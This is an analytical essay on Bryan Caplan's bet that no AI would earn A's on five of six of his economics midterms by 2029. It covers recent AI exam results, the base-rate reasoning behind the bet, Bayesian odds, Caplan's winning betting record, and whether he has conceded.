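AI has improved a great deal since then. The clearest recent evidence from exams that professors wrote and marked themselves comes from the University of Maryland's law school. In spring 2025, seven professors there gave their final exams to o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and graded it on the same curve as their students. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) lists three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, the older GPT-4-turbo would have earned between a B+ and a D.

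The professors could explain o3's two lowest grades. In administrative law, its training data did not include the Supreme Court decision that overruled a central precedent. On the other exam, they had forgotten to give it part of the instructions. They also reran one exam with 70,000 words of the professor's class notes, and o3 did slightly worse, although that was only one exam.

The professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* reports that it earned two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 had not noticeably outperformed o3 and had arguably done worse, though they cautioned that the sample was small.

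Under the terms of the exam bet, however, GPT-5.5 did clearly better than o3, because an A- counts as an A and an A+ earns nothing extra. By that count, o3 earned five A's on eight exams and GPT-5.5 earned seven. Barnett needs at least five A's on six exams. Of the 28 possible sets of six from these eight exams, o3 would have met that requirement in only 3, about 11 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in all 28. Much of the difference comes from the ruling and instructions that o3 was missing. Caplan's exams could cause the same problems if he asks about recent events or relies on context that only his students have.

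There is less recent evidence from economics. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave his 86 students a take-home exam on which they averaged 96 per cent, compared with the usual 65 to 80. According to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, he believes most of them used AI, because ChatGPT gave him nearly identical answers, including a convoluted proof that many students had also chosen over a more direct one. When he held the final exam in a supervised room, the average fell to 48.6 per cent. If he is right, AI can now produce near-perfect answers to a university economics exam, though he did not grade the AI's own answers separately.

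*EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, compared AI models with three economists, who each answered ten questions per task. On one task, the economists scored 70.0 per cent and commercial models averaged 68.9. On a harder subset, where the difficulty was telling whether an effect was positive or negative, the economists scored 47.2 per cent and the models 36.3. On another task, the models scored more than twice as high as the economists. The comparison is only exploratory because it included so few economists, but the harder subset resembles the questions on which GPT-4 lost most of its marks in 2023.

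These results suggest that an AI today would probably earn at least five A's on six midterms like the two GPT-4 took. Barnett's main risk is that Caplan's later exams will be different. One reader told Caplan that he could win the bet by writing a test around AIs' mistakes. Landsburg's exam shows that students can do well on questions that an AI fails. Those questions are probably a weaker obstacle now, because models like o3, which came after GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, do the step-by-step work that the commenter had to ask for. Barnett was confident enough in April 2023 to offer Landsburg an even-odds bet that an AI would earn A's on more than 75 per cent of his exams before 2028.

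Barnett could appeal against a tricky exam, but Tabarrok, the arbiter, has called Landsburg's questions excellent, so he might not consider such an exam flawed.

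## The base-rate argument behind the bet

Caplan's reasons for expecting to win had little to do with economics exams. He argued from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a whole class of similar cases. Caplan set out the argument in one short paragraph above the contract. In full, it runs as follows:

1. At least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver.
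2. AI is a new technology like the others.
3. The AI output that Caplan had checked himself fell short of the praise.
4. So no AI would earn A's on five of his six midterms by January 2029.

Caplan also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing is as important as you think it is while you are thinking about it. He wrote that the enthusiasm for AI looked more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction. He acknowledged that AI could be the exception but doubted it.

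Kahneman's maxim and the remark about hysteria add little to the 95 per cent figure, because all three express the same idea, that people get carried away by new things. The maxim and the remark would be separate evidence only if people were more carried away by AI than they had been by the technologies already included in that figure.

### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Caplan cited no study and listed no technologies, so his 95 per cent is best read as an experienced sceptic's guess. To calculate such a figure, someone would have to list new technologies, record what their promoters promised, choose a date for checking, and decide how large a shortfall counts as gross. Each choice would affect the result. For example, a list taken from old press releases would contain many forgotten products, while one taken from history books would contain mostly successes.

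Whether a technology is judged a success depends a great deal on when it is checked. In 1995, the research firm Gartner introduced the hype cycle, the best-known model of excitement about new technologies. Its five phases run from a breakthrough to a plateau where the technology is productive. If the model is right, a technology can look like a failure in one year and a success some years later. But studies suggest that technologies follow the pattern inconsistently at best, so the model cannot supply the data that Caplan's figure lacks.

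Whether a technology underdelivers also depends on how much was promised. A commenter on Aaronson's blog recalled that Ford began work in 1925 on the Flivver, a small aircraft meant to become the Model T of the air, and that everyone was going to have a flying car. Aviation has underdelivered by that standard for a century, yet it transformed travel. Caplan's 95 per cent could therefore be accurate and still include some very useful technologies.

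### Which past cases to count

The quality of a base rate depends on its reference class, the set of past cases it comes from. Caplan used new technologies in general. He could have used AI alone, which would have supported him because AI enthusiasts had made premature claims for decades. One of his readers cited Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* despite answering "Toronto" in a category about American cities. IBM hoped to use it in medicine, but it did not work there.

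Language models were a more encouraging reference class. They had improved quickly, and several of Caplan's readers were more impressed by the speed of improvement than by anything the models could yet do.

Exams taken by language models were the closest match to the bet, but very few results were public in January 2023. A reader who taught strategic management reported giving ChatGPT his final exam and having a colleague mark the answers without knowing their source. ChatGPT scored comfortably above average, although some answers were much worse than others. A more striking result from September 2022 was still private, so Caplan had no way of knowing about it. In a passage that Aaronson quoted in March 2023, Bill Gates described a meeting with OpenAI where he watched a GPT model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school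 students take for college credit. The model also answered six open-ended questions, and an outside expert gave it the highest possible grade.

Caplan had some reason to use a broad reference class, since a narrower one would resemble AI more closely but contain fewer examples. However, most examples in his class, such as flying cars, were never tested with exams. Their record is evidence about whether AI would fall short of its promoters' claims, but only indirect evidence about whether it would earn A's.

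### The output Caplan had checked

Caplan had also tried DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which could not draw even simple panels for his next graphic novel. He thought this failure, like ChatGPT's D, supported his suspicion of the enthusiasts.

The D was good evidence against Tabarrok's claim about their students. It was weak evidence about how AI would perform in 2029, because a single exam shows how good a system is on one day, not how fast its successors will improve. Caplan also noticed some evidence against his side of the bet. ChatGPT's versatility impressed him most, since most people dodge most questions and the software tried to answer almost anything.

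### An overhyped technology can still earn an A

Even if AI was bound to disappoint, it might still pass Caplan's exams. Suppose that AI has a chance *h* of living up to its promises, and that it would certainly win the bet for Barnett if it did. Suppose also that a disappointing AI has a chance *x* of winning it anyway. Then

P(Barnett wins) = *h* + (1 − *h*)*x*.

With *h* at 5 per cent, Barnett's chance of winning is 5 per cent only if *x* is zero. If *x* is 40 per cent, his chance is 43 per cent. He needed a 63 per cent chance to break even at 4 per cent interest, which would require *x* to be about 61 per cent. So Caplan's side of the bet was attractive even if a disappointing AI had a fair chance of passing, but the 95 per cent figure was not the main reason.

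After GPT-4 earned an A, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each exam had an even chance of an A and the results were independent, Barnett would have had only about an 11 per cent chance of getting his five A's, so Caplan could have expected AI to become a good student and still been confident of winning. He described these expectations after the fact, so they may not be exactly what he thought in January. But they suggest that requiring five A's out of six protected him more than the failure rate of new technologies did.

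Later press coverage gave examples of the same gap. In August 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's A, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2024) described generative AI's painful fall from favour in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, though she thought the fall was not a bad thing. Fortune (2025) reported on a debate over whether companies' adoption of AI had stalled. Bill Briggs, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Deloitte, told the magazine that he did not expect a repeat of the dotcom bust. Whether or not the sceptics were right about adoption, OpenAI's o3 had already earned A's on law school exams that spring.

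In January 2023, some of Caplan's readers saw that AI could improve greatly without earning A's on his exams. One expected AI to become extremely useful but would not have bet on exams, because passing them has little economic value and developers might not aim for it. This reader would have preferred a bet on marketing copy or television scripts. Another predicted that by 2029 everyone would know that AI aces college exams, but that Caplan would still win because his own exams are so idiosyncratic.

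### The trend and the chess-playing horse

Barnett's objection was that Caplan had looked at the grade and ignored the ten years of progress behind it.

Aaronson made a slightly different point by comparing ChatGPT to a chess-playing horse. A horse that won three games in ten would be astonishing, even though it would be a poor chess player. He thought the comparison was almost literally true. Aaronson told Caplan that, for most of his own life, an AI that could get a D on that exam would have been a science-fiction fantasy, especially given how strictly Caplan marks.

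Caplan replied, in a passage Barnett quotes, that some software is already miraculous and that Google is amazing by absolute standards, but that ChatGPT was not, "for now". If one of his children had written it, he would have been celebrating. Caplan and Aaronson could both be right, because Caplan was judging ChatGPT by its usefulness and Aaronson by what anyone had thought possible. The horse analogy gives no reason to expect an A, since the horse might go on winning three games in ten for the rest of its life. Barnett's ten-year comparison does give one, because it is about change.

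The strength of the base-rate argument depends on where the trend starts. If the best AI of early 2013 would have scored zero, the average gain up to ChatGPT's 31 was 3.1 points a year. Six more years at that pace would bring the score to about 50, a B. One of Caplan's readers guessed that the best AI would have scored zero as recently as four years before ChatGPT. In that case the gain was almost 8 points a year, and the score in 2029 would be about 77, an A. Caplan's expectation lies between the two. He was also extrapolating a trend, but he disagreed with Barnett about its speed.

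Both lines predicted slower progress than actually occurred. GPT-4 scored 73 in March 2023, a score the faster line would not have reached until 2028 and the slower one until 2036. Exam points are a crude measure of ability, so these dates are rough, but they show that drawing a straight line through earlier scores was little help in predicting GPT-4's.

Another reader doubted that past improvement was any guide to future progress. His first answering machine was the size of a cereal box and used two cassettes. Digital voicemail is far more sophisticated but does basically the same job, and he suggested that ChatGPT might be a similar refinement. GPT-4's A counts against this, because GPT-4 correctly explained comparative advantage, which ChatGPT could not do on the same exam.

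Aaronson returned to the argument after GPT-4 came out. In his satire, children run to watch the Wright brothers fly over an Ohio cornfield while their parents tell them the machine is an amusing toy that will never carry passengers across continents. One commenter objected that people had used this analogy to defend millions of wild ideas, most of them stupid. This base-rate argument is fair against anyone whose only evidence is that people laughed at the Wrights. Aaronson answered that the idea was no longer wild because, in terms of the analogy, the aeroplane was already flying.

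### Always predicting failure

A reader of Caplan's post objected more generally that someone who applies a 95 per cent failure rate to every new technology will always predict failure. Such a person will be right at least 95 per cent of the time but will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore.

Another reader linked to *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, an essay on the same problem in which the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a futurist who dismisses every announcement from a technology company. The futurist has the best record in his profession, but a rock carved with "nothing ever changes" could replace him. Alexander also describes an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes raise false alarms, while cultists always report that all is well, so over five centuries the queens promote the cultists until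 nobody else is left. By Alexander's figures, someone who always predicted no eruption, without looking at the volcano, would have about a 61 per cent chance of being right for 500 years in a row. A long run of correct predictions may therefore be very weak evidence of good judgement.

Alexander also worries about double counting. If the rule alone makes something 99.9 per cent certain and several experts then agree, a listener may raise that to 99.999 per cent. But if the experts were all applying the same rule without saying so, their agreement adds no evidence, and the listener should have stayed at 99.9 per cent.

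The blogger Zvi, in *Rock is Strong*, replied that with proper scorekeeping the futurist's score would collapse the first time something dramatic happened. That depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one of 20 technologies turns out to be transformative, and one forecaster gave each a 0.1 per cent chance while another gave each 5 per cent. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, are 0.050 and 0.048. Their logarithmic scores, which penalise near-certain forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong, are 0.35 and 0.20. Lower is better on both. Zvi is right about the logarithmic score, but on the Brier score Alexander's rock does almost as well as a careful user of the base rate.

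A forecaster who can recognise the exception does better on both scores. If he gives the transformative technology 50 per cent and the others 5 per cent, his Brier score is 0.015. To do that, he has to adjust the base rate to the evidence for each technology.

### Working out the odds

One of Caplan's readers pointed out that a base rate is supposed to work this way. It is a starting point, and Bayes' rule gives the method for revising it:

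new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if AI is an exception than if it is ordinary hype. A 5 per cent chance that AI is an exception is odds of 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 19, or a chance of 10/29 (about 34 per cent). A ratio of 19 makes the odds even, or a chance of 50 per cent.

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 2,000 hyped technologies, 100 are exceptions and 1,900 are not. Suppose that half of the exceptions, but only 5 per cent of the others, progress as rapidly as language models had by January 2023. Then 50 exceptions and 95 disappointments progress that rapidly, so 50 of these 145 technologies, about 34 per cent, are exceptions.

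The table shows how the answer changes with the likelihood ratio and with the starting point.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 34% | 71% |
| 19 | 16% | 50% | 83% |
| 100 | 50% | 84% | 96% |

Nobody measured the likelihood ratio, so reasonable people could disagree about it. A reader who argued against Caplan thought that the progress of the previous couple of years was far more than enough to overcome odds of 19 to 1. The D that Caplan gave the AI would lower the ratio. If an exception were half as likely as ordinary hype to start with a D, a ratio of 10 would fall to 5, and the chance that AI was an exception would fall to 21 per cent.

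The starting probability matters as much. With a likelihood ratio of 10, someone who starts with a 1 per cent chance that AI is an exception ends at 9 per cent, while someone who starts at 20 per cent ends at 71 per cent. Caplan's "at least 95 per cent" is consistent with starting at 1 per cent, and 20 per cent is hard to rule out without data.

### The case for base rates

The best argument for starting from a base rate comes from research on forecasts that ignore one. In the 1970s Kahneman joined a team writing a school textbook on decision-making, which the members expected to finish in about two years. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. He had not considered this in his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight years. Kahneman called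 a forecast based on similar cases the outside view, and one based on the details of the plan the inside view. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, later found that the best forecasters tend to begin with the outside view and then adjust.

Caplan had good reason to want such a check in January 2023, because he heard about AI mainly from excited friends, who were likely to send him its successes. Zvi thinks the rock is a bad way to predict the future, but he imagines the best forecaster keeping it on their desk as a reminder not to get overexcited. He also thinks a security guard with a "no robbers" rock should ignore it when someone shouts "Stop! Thief!"

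Even if AI is an exception, GPT-4's A does not refute the 95 per cent failure rate, which allows for one exception in every 20 technologies. If the true failure rate were 80 per cent, an exception would be four times as likely, so a single one is only modest evidence for the lower rate. Caplan also tested AI because his friends kept praising it, so it was not a random draw.

The case does count against how Caplan used the figure. He moved from a claim about hype to a prediction about exams, and he adjusted too little for how fast language models had been improving. He wrote in March that base rates had failed him, but he had used a rate for a different question. For a base rate on the bet, he would have needed the scores of successive language models on exams like his, and in January 2023 he had marked only one model's exam.

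## Caplan's unbroken winning record

By the time Barnett challenged him, Caplan had been betting publicly on base rates for about 16 years and had won every bet that had come due.

Caplan's *My Complete Bet Inventory* (2010) listed ten bets, one of which he had already won. By April 2016 his list had grown to 22 bets, with 9 wins, no losses and 13 pending. He reached 14 wins in June 2017, 19 in March 2019, 20 at the start of 2020 and 21 that August. By his own count he had 23 in April 2023. The Guardian's 2023 headline, *This economist won every bet he made on the future*, slightly overstated his record, because several of his bets were still open.

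Barnett credited Caplan with 24 wins rather than 23. The difference may depend on what counts as one bet. A reader of Econlib (2020) noticed that some entries in Caplan's inventory cover bets with several people on the same question, so counting each opponent gives a higher number. The safer number is 23, because Caplan keeps the inventory and Barnett did not explain his figure.

### The bets and their terms

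In 2007 Caplan bet $200 against $1 that Ron Paul, a libertarian congressman, would not be the next president. Someone who risks *r* dollars to win *w* breaks even on average if his chance of winning is *r*/(*r* + *w*), which for this bet is 200/201, or 99.5 per cent. His other bets had very different terms.

| Caplan bet that | He risked | To win | Chance he needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
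| Ron Paul would not be the next president | $200 | $1 | 99.5% |
| US inflation would not exceed 5% before 2016 | $100 | $3 | 97% |
| Elizabeth Warren would not win the presidency | $100 | $50 | 67% |
| European unemployment would exceed American by at least 1.5 points | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| No large country would leave the European Union before 2020 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| US unemployment would fall below 5% by September 2033 | $1 | $10 | 9% |

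The bet on European unemployment was with John Quiggin, an Australian economist. Caplan first proposed that he would win only if Europe's average rate over 2009–2018 was at least 1 percentage point above America's. Quiggin asked for 2.5, and they settled on 1.5. In *Quiggin Takes My Euro-Bet*, Caplan put his chance of winning at about 60 per cent.

When Caplan made the bet, American unemployment had just overtaken Europe's, and the first few years went badly for him. Quiggin, writing as John Q (2012), reported in *My bet with Bryan Caplan* that he had been consistently ahead. But over the whole decade unemployment averaged 10.3 per cent in Europe and 6.8 per cent in the United States, a gap 2 points wider than Caplan needed to win. Quiggin conceded, although according to Econlib he could have held out for slightly different figures because the European average included four countries that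 were not in the contract. In Bet On It's *Quiggin on Our European Unemployment Bet*, he said he had failed to foresee Europe's austerity policies and the mistakes of its central bank.

Caplan came much closer to losing the European Union bet. In 2008 he bet the commentator Mark Steyn that no member country with more than 10 million people would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left on 31 January 2020, a month after the deadline. Caplan reported that Steyn agreed Caplan had won "fair and square". The economist David Henderson, who had taken the same side as Steyn, had already paid.

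Readers of Bet On It argued over whether Caplan had won on a technicality. One pointed out that the original dispute was about whether the European Union was on the brink of collapse, so losing because one country left would have been the technicality. Another replied that one departure was a very bad proxy for collapse, and that both bettors had been overconfident to accept it. Caplan was right that the European Union was not about to collapse, but under the terms he agreed to, his win depended on how long Britain's negotiations took.

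The last bet in the table was with Cowen, who was so sure that American unemployment would stay high that in 2013 he gave Caplan odds of 10 to 1. The rate fell to 4.9 per cent in January 2016, more than 17 years before the deadline. In *I Win My Long-Term Unemployment Bet with Tyler*, Caplan (2016) explained that, in the figures since 1948, unemployment rises unpredictably but then falls by about 1 point a year. He therefore expected it to fall from its peak of 10 per cent in early 2010 to 5 per cent by 2015. One commenter was less sure the bet was safe because, by his reading of the same graph, the rate had stayed above 5 per cent from 1974 to 1997.

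### Caplan's explanation

In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan credits his record to two habits. He starts from long-run averages and assumes that the latest news is a distraction, as he did with unemployment. He also looks for people who treat an exaggeration as the literal truth, and offers to bet against them. When the commentator John Podhoretz wrote that a nuclear deal effectively ensured that Iran would be a nuclear state within ten years, Caplan tried to get him to bet on it, without success.

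Scott Sumner, an economist who blogged alongside Caplan, offered the simpler explanation that Caplan almost always takes the side a betting market would take. Caplan thought this was circular because no market exists for most of the questions he bets on, so Sumner still had to explain how Caplan works out what the market price would be.

Caplan concedes that one win proves little, because the winner may have been lucky or the loser may have offered foolish odds. In Econlib (2017), when he had won 14 out of 14 bets, he compared a single bet to a tennis match and a betting record to a tennis ranking. After his 21st win he wrote in Econlib (2020) that a consistent winning record is "almost all signal". Despite his perfect betting record, he had not foreseen the pandemic, the global shutdown or the stock market's recovery, as he admitted in the same post.

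### How surprising 23 straight wins are

Luck alone cannot explain the streak, but winning every bet is much less remarkable if each one was fairly safe. If every bet has the same chance *p* of winning and the results are independent, the chance of winning all 23 is *p*²³.

| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning all 23 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 8.4 million |
| 60% | 1 in 127,000 |
| 80% | 0.6% |
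| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 97% | 50% |

A bettor with a 97 per cent chance of winning each bet would have an even chance of matching Caplan's perfect record. A bettor whose chance was below about 88 per cent would match it less than one time in 20, so Caplan's chance of winning a typical bet was probably higher than that.

His bets were not all equally safe, which makes the streak more surprising. If he had a 97 per cent chance of winning each of 22 bets and the 60 per cent chance he gave himself against Quiggin on the other, his chance of winning them all falls from 50 to 31 per cent. But the 23 wins amount to fewer than 23 separate tests, because some of the bets were related. Two of his early bets were that inflation would stay low over overlapping periods. Two others depended on how quickly American unemployment fell after the 2008 recession, so someone who was right about the recovery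 would probably have won both of them.

Sumner made a similar calculation at Econlib when the record stood at 20. Someone who guesses 20 coin tosses has less than one chance in a million of getting them all right. Sumner thought most of the bets were close enough to even odds to make this a useful comparison, but he would have taken Caplan's side on most of them and expected to win about 16. With an 80 per cent chance on each bet, Caplan would have had about a 1.2 per cent chance of winning all 20. Sumner named some bets that Caplan might easily have lost. In 2008, Caplan bet at even odds that petrol would cost no more than $3 a gallon ten years later, after inflation, and Sumner thought he might have lost without the boom in American shale oil. Caplan also bet against Hillary Clinton in 2016, and would have lost if she had won a few more votes in the Midwest.

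### Skill at forecasting or at choosing bets

The writer Richard Hanania replied to Sumner that Caplan picks his opponents. He argued that winning at even odds is impressive against a market or an expert consensus, but less so against the dumbest predictions someone can find online. Sumner agreed that a smart bettor would win all 20 bets far more often than one time in a million.

For example, Steve Pearlstein bet Caplan $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the 2016 Republican nomination. A reader of Econlib (2016) asked why anyone smart would accept even odds when a prediction market was paying 10 to 1 on Cruz. If that reader had the price right, the odds implied that Cruz had about a 9 per cent chance, and Caplan about a 91 per cent chance of winning the bet.

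The statistician Andrew Gelman made the same point more admiringly in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*. He thought even 21 wins out of 23 would have been impressive, although Caplan had been lucky with the European Union. He attributed the record to Caplan's good judgement about "what pitches to swing at". People come to Caplan with strong, unrealistic opinions, and he turns them into bets with clear terms. One of Gelman's readers objected that nobody knows how many bets Caplan has turned down. Another thought all of Caplan's bets were on the status quo, and that the small stakes persuaded people to take the other side.

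This weakens the comparison with tennis. A bettor can build a perfect record by accepting only bets he expects to win, whereas a tennis player cannot earn a high ranking by playing only opponents he expects to beat. Suppose an exceptionally insightful forecaster has a 97 per cent chance of winning each bet, and an ordinary one who accepts only safe bets has a 95 per cent chance. The first would win all 23 bets 50 per cent of the time and the second 31 per cent of the time, so the streak is only 1.6 times as likely for the first. It is about four million times as likely for the first as for someone tossing a coin. The record is therefore overwhelming evidence that Caplan was not guessing, but weak evidence that he knows more than a careful person who accepts only safe bets.

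Caplan did not always wait for a safe bet, however. A reader of Bet On It asked whether he would ever accept a bet he thought was 80/20. He had accepted a riskier one in 2009, when he gave himself only a 60 per cent chance of winning against Quiggin.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made his own bet against Caplan in 2017, thought the critics were being too clever. "Bryan wins a lot of bets. It means something important", he wrote in the comments on the post about the 14 wins. He was right that choosing bets well is a skill. To keep winning, Caplan had to notice when confident people were wrong and get them to commit to a checkable claim. Another reader of Sumner's post observed that turning a prediction into a bet usually narrows it. For example, a pundit who predicted the collapse of the European Union ended up betting that one country would leave within 12 years.

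The record was less useful as a guide to the exam bet. Another commenter on the 2017 post argued that 14 wins on a single subject would be more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects, because expertise is specialised. None of the 22 bets on Caplan's 2016 list was about how fast a technology would improve. Also, Caplan usually looks for someone who has made an extravagant claim, but this time Barnett challenged him.

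### Whether the losers believed what they bet on

A win shows that Caplan judged a question better than his opponent only if the opponent believed his own side of the bet. Noah Smith (2013), in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, showed that a bettor may not. Smith, an economics blogger, bet the economist Brad DeLong that US inflation would exceed 5 per cent by July 2015, and DeLong gave him odds of 50 to 1. From this bet alone, one would conclude that Smith saw at least a 2 per cent chance of such inflation. But he had also bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay below 5 per cent, giving him odds of only 25 to 1.

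The stakes were pizza dinners. If inflation rose above 5 per cent, Smith would win 50 dinners from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25. If it did not, he would win one and lose one, so he could not lose overall, whatever he thought about inflation. He added that people also bet for fun, for pride or to make a public point.

Caplan replied in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that most people do not think this way. They make each decision separately, so someone who bets on inflation is almost certainly thinking about inflation. Tabarrok agreed in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that bets usually reveal beliefs, though not always. Smith could cancel out his bet because two people offered different odds on the same thing, but most private bets are too unusual for that. For example, Tabarrok had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, and nobody else was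 offering odds on that.

Cowen used Caplan's own work against him. Caplan had argued that people become more rational as they have more at stake, which implies that they are least careful with small bets. Cowen thought people made small bets mostly to express loyalties, as sports fans do.

His argument is strongest against the smallest bets, including his own. One reader remarked that Cowen could not have been extremely confident if he was risking only $10. Another, at Econlib (2016), called Caplan's sums trivial and asked whether his outstanding bets totaled even $1,000. If he had lost all ten of the pending bets with clear stakes on the April 2016 list, he would have owed about $1,150, including $100 for a bet on India's fertility rate that would pay him $200 if he won. These sums were enough to make a public loss embarrassing, but some of his opponents may have accepted poor odds for the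 pleasure of taking a stand.

### What a better record would look like

Counting wins can rank bettors in the wrong order. Suppose one person bets $1 at 10 to 1 on each of 100 events that have a 20 per cent chance. He will lose about 80 of these bets but come out about $120 ahead. A second person makes 100 bets on Ron Paul's terms, risking $200 to win $1, with a 99 per cent chance each time. He will win about 99 of them but lose about $101 overall. For this reason, several of Caplan's readers wanted to know how much money he had made, and one said that a perfect record meant he wasn't placing enough bets.

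A commenter on Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021) suggested that a better test would be for Caplan to publish 50 or 100 predictions for the coming year, give each a probability and report the results, as Scott Alexander does. If Caplan gave each of 50 events a 60 per cent chance, about 30 should happen. If all 50 happened, he would have a perfect record but would have badly underestimated his own knowledge. Publishing every prediction would also remove the problem of the bets he had turned down.

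Even accurate probabilities would not show that Caplan knew more than other people. To show that, he would have to beat a price that many people had helped to set. He could do so, for example, by giving 60 per cent to events that a prediction market priced at 40 per cent, if about 60 per cent of them then happened. Another reader of the same post said he would be far more impressed by a winning streak against such a market. Caplan's private bets cannot provide this evidence because most had no market price for comparison.

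### The temperature bet

Caplan will probably lose a bet he made in 2014. He had offered on Twitter to bet that a pause in global warming would continue for another 15 years. He explained at Econlib that he wanted favourable odds because the experts were claiming knowledge while he was claiming ignorance. The economist and comedian Yoram Bauman gave him 3 to 1, so Caplan staked $333.33 against $1,000. Tabarrok, who later arbitrated the exam bet, took the same side as Caplan and staked $200 against another $1,000.

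Caplan's side wins the bet with Bauman if the average global temperature over 2015–2029 is no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Bauman relied on climate projections of about 0.2°C of warming a decade, which would put the later period about 0.3°C above the earlier one. According to Standup Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026), the first 11 years averaged 1.01°C above the twentieth-century average. For Caplan to win, the 15-year average must be no more than 0.68°C above it, so the remaining four years would have to average about a quarter of a degree below the twentieth-century figure. Traders on Manifold's *Will Bryan Caplan win bet that global temperature will not rise*, a play-money market, gave him a 5 per cent chance.

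Caplan needed a 25 per cent chance of winning to break even at those odds, so a loss would not by itself show that he was foolish to accept. But the bet went against his first habit, because he expected a recent pause to continue although the longer record showed warming. If he loses, the $333.33 loss will exceed the $264 he won on all six bets in the table above. Unless he concedes early, the exam bet will come due 11 months before the temperature bet ends.

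## Expecting to lose, conceding and losing

Caplan has expected to lose the exam bet since March 2023. There is no public record that he has conceded it, and he cannot have lost it yet because the deciding test has not taken place.

A bettor expects to lose when he thinks the other side will probably win. He concedes when he declares the bet over and pays, whether or not the deadline has come. He loses when events meet the conditions in the contract, which for Caplan means an AI earning A's on at least five of the six exams.

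Expecting to lose a bet, conceding it and losing it can each happen without the others. Caplan may expect to lose and still win, and Barnett once conceded a bet that he did not think he had lost yet. Metaculus, a forecasting site, resolves its questions about Caplan's wagers according to his public statements about who won, so a remark that he will probably lose leaves them open. Manifold copied one of these questions.

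### What Caplan said, and when

In the March 2023 post about GPT-4's score of 73, Caplan wrote "I'm not conceding the bet". He still gave himself a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck.

On 3 April Caplan reported the second A, on the Economics 309 midterm. He no longer doubted GPT-4's ability, but he did not concede or give a new estimate of his chances. In a Guardian interview published three days later, he said it was "a reasonable forecast that I will lose the bet at this point" and that he was just hoping to get lucky. He had taken the same position in March, when he also gave percentages.

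Later that month, Aaronson wrote in *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!* that Caplan agreed this would probably be one of the first public bets he would ever have to concede. Aaronson added that Caplan had not yet "formally" conceded, but only because of technicalities in the bet's structure.

Caplan seems to have said very little about the bet after that. In March 2024 Metaculus opened its collection of questions on his wagers and wrote that he had logged more than 20 public bets and "has yet to lose a single one". Metaculus also thanked Caplan for his involvement in the series, so he could have corrected this if he had conceded the year before.

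A separate Metaculus question, *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020), was still open in October 2024, and its 34 forecasters gave a median date of 9 January 2025. The forecast put a quarter of the probability on dates before late December 2023, which had already passed. Many of the forecasters had probably not updated their answers for some time, which makes the forecast weaker evidence.

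In February 2025 traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7 per cent chance of winning the exam bet, according to the related questions listed beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The market was still open, which implies that Caplan had not yet announced the result.

On 21 April 2026 Caplan announced another bet about AI, on the same terms as his wager with Yudkowsky. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. Caplan remarked that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. When he wrote in the same post, "My defeat is even more foreseeable in 2026 than it was in 2017", he was describing what people who expect AI to destroy humanity ought to think about the end-of-the-world bet. Quoted alone, the line could be mistaken for a concession of the exam bet, which he did not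 mention.

By 4 December 2026, no concession, payment or six-exam test had become public. The two men could have settled privately, but that would be out of character for Caplan, who announces his bets and their results on his blog.

### Why people may think he conceded in 2023

Caplan did not concede in 2023, though a Guardian interview could easily lead readers to think he did. The interviewer said Caplan had bet that no AI could get A's on five of six exams, "and now one has". At that point he had given GPT-4 two midterms. Caplan answered the question about the size of the stake without correcting the premise, at least in the condensed version the newspaper printed.

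Aaronson misstated the terms differently, writing that Caplan had bet that no AI would score an A on his exam before the deadline. Under those terms, Caplan would have lost in March 2023, and any remaining reason not to concede would indeed look like a technicality.

The word "concede" can also cause confusion because it can mean admitting that a loss is likely as well as accepting a loss. Metaculus wrote that Caplan "concedes his streak is unlikely to continue much longer", and quoted him saying in 2020 that he would almost surely lose eventually because he was going to keep betting. That admission was about his future record and came more than two years before the exam bet existed. In 2023, Caplan similarly admitted that he would probably lose the exam bet, but he kept it open.

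### The chance of five A's

Suppose an AI has the same chance *p* of an A on each exam, and that the results are independent. It earns all six A's with probability *p*⁶. To earn exactly five, it must miss one exam, and there are six exams it could miss, each with probability *p*⁵(1 − *p*). So

P(Barnett wins) = *p*⁶ + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*).

| Chance of an A on each exam | All six A's | Exactly five | Barnett wins | Caplan wins |
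|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 9% | 11% | 89% |
| 70% | 12% | 30% | 42% | 58% |
| 80% | 26% | 39% | 66% | 34% |
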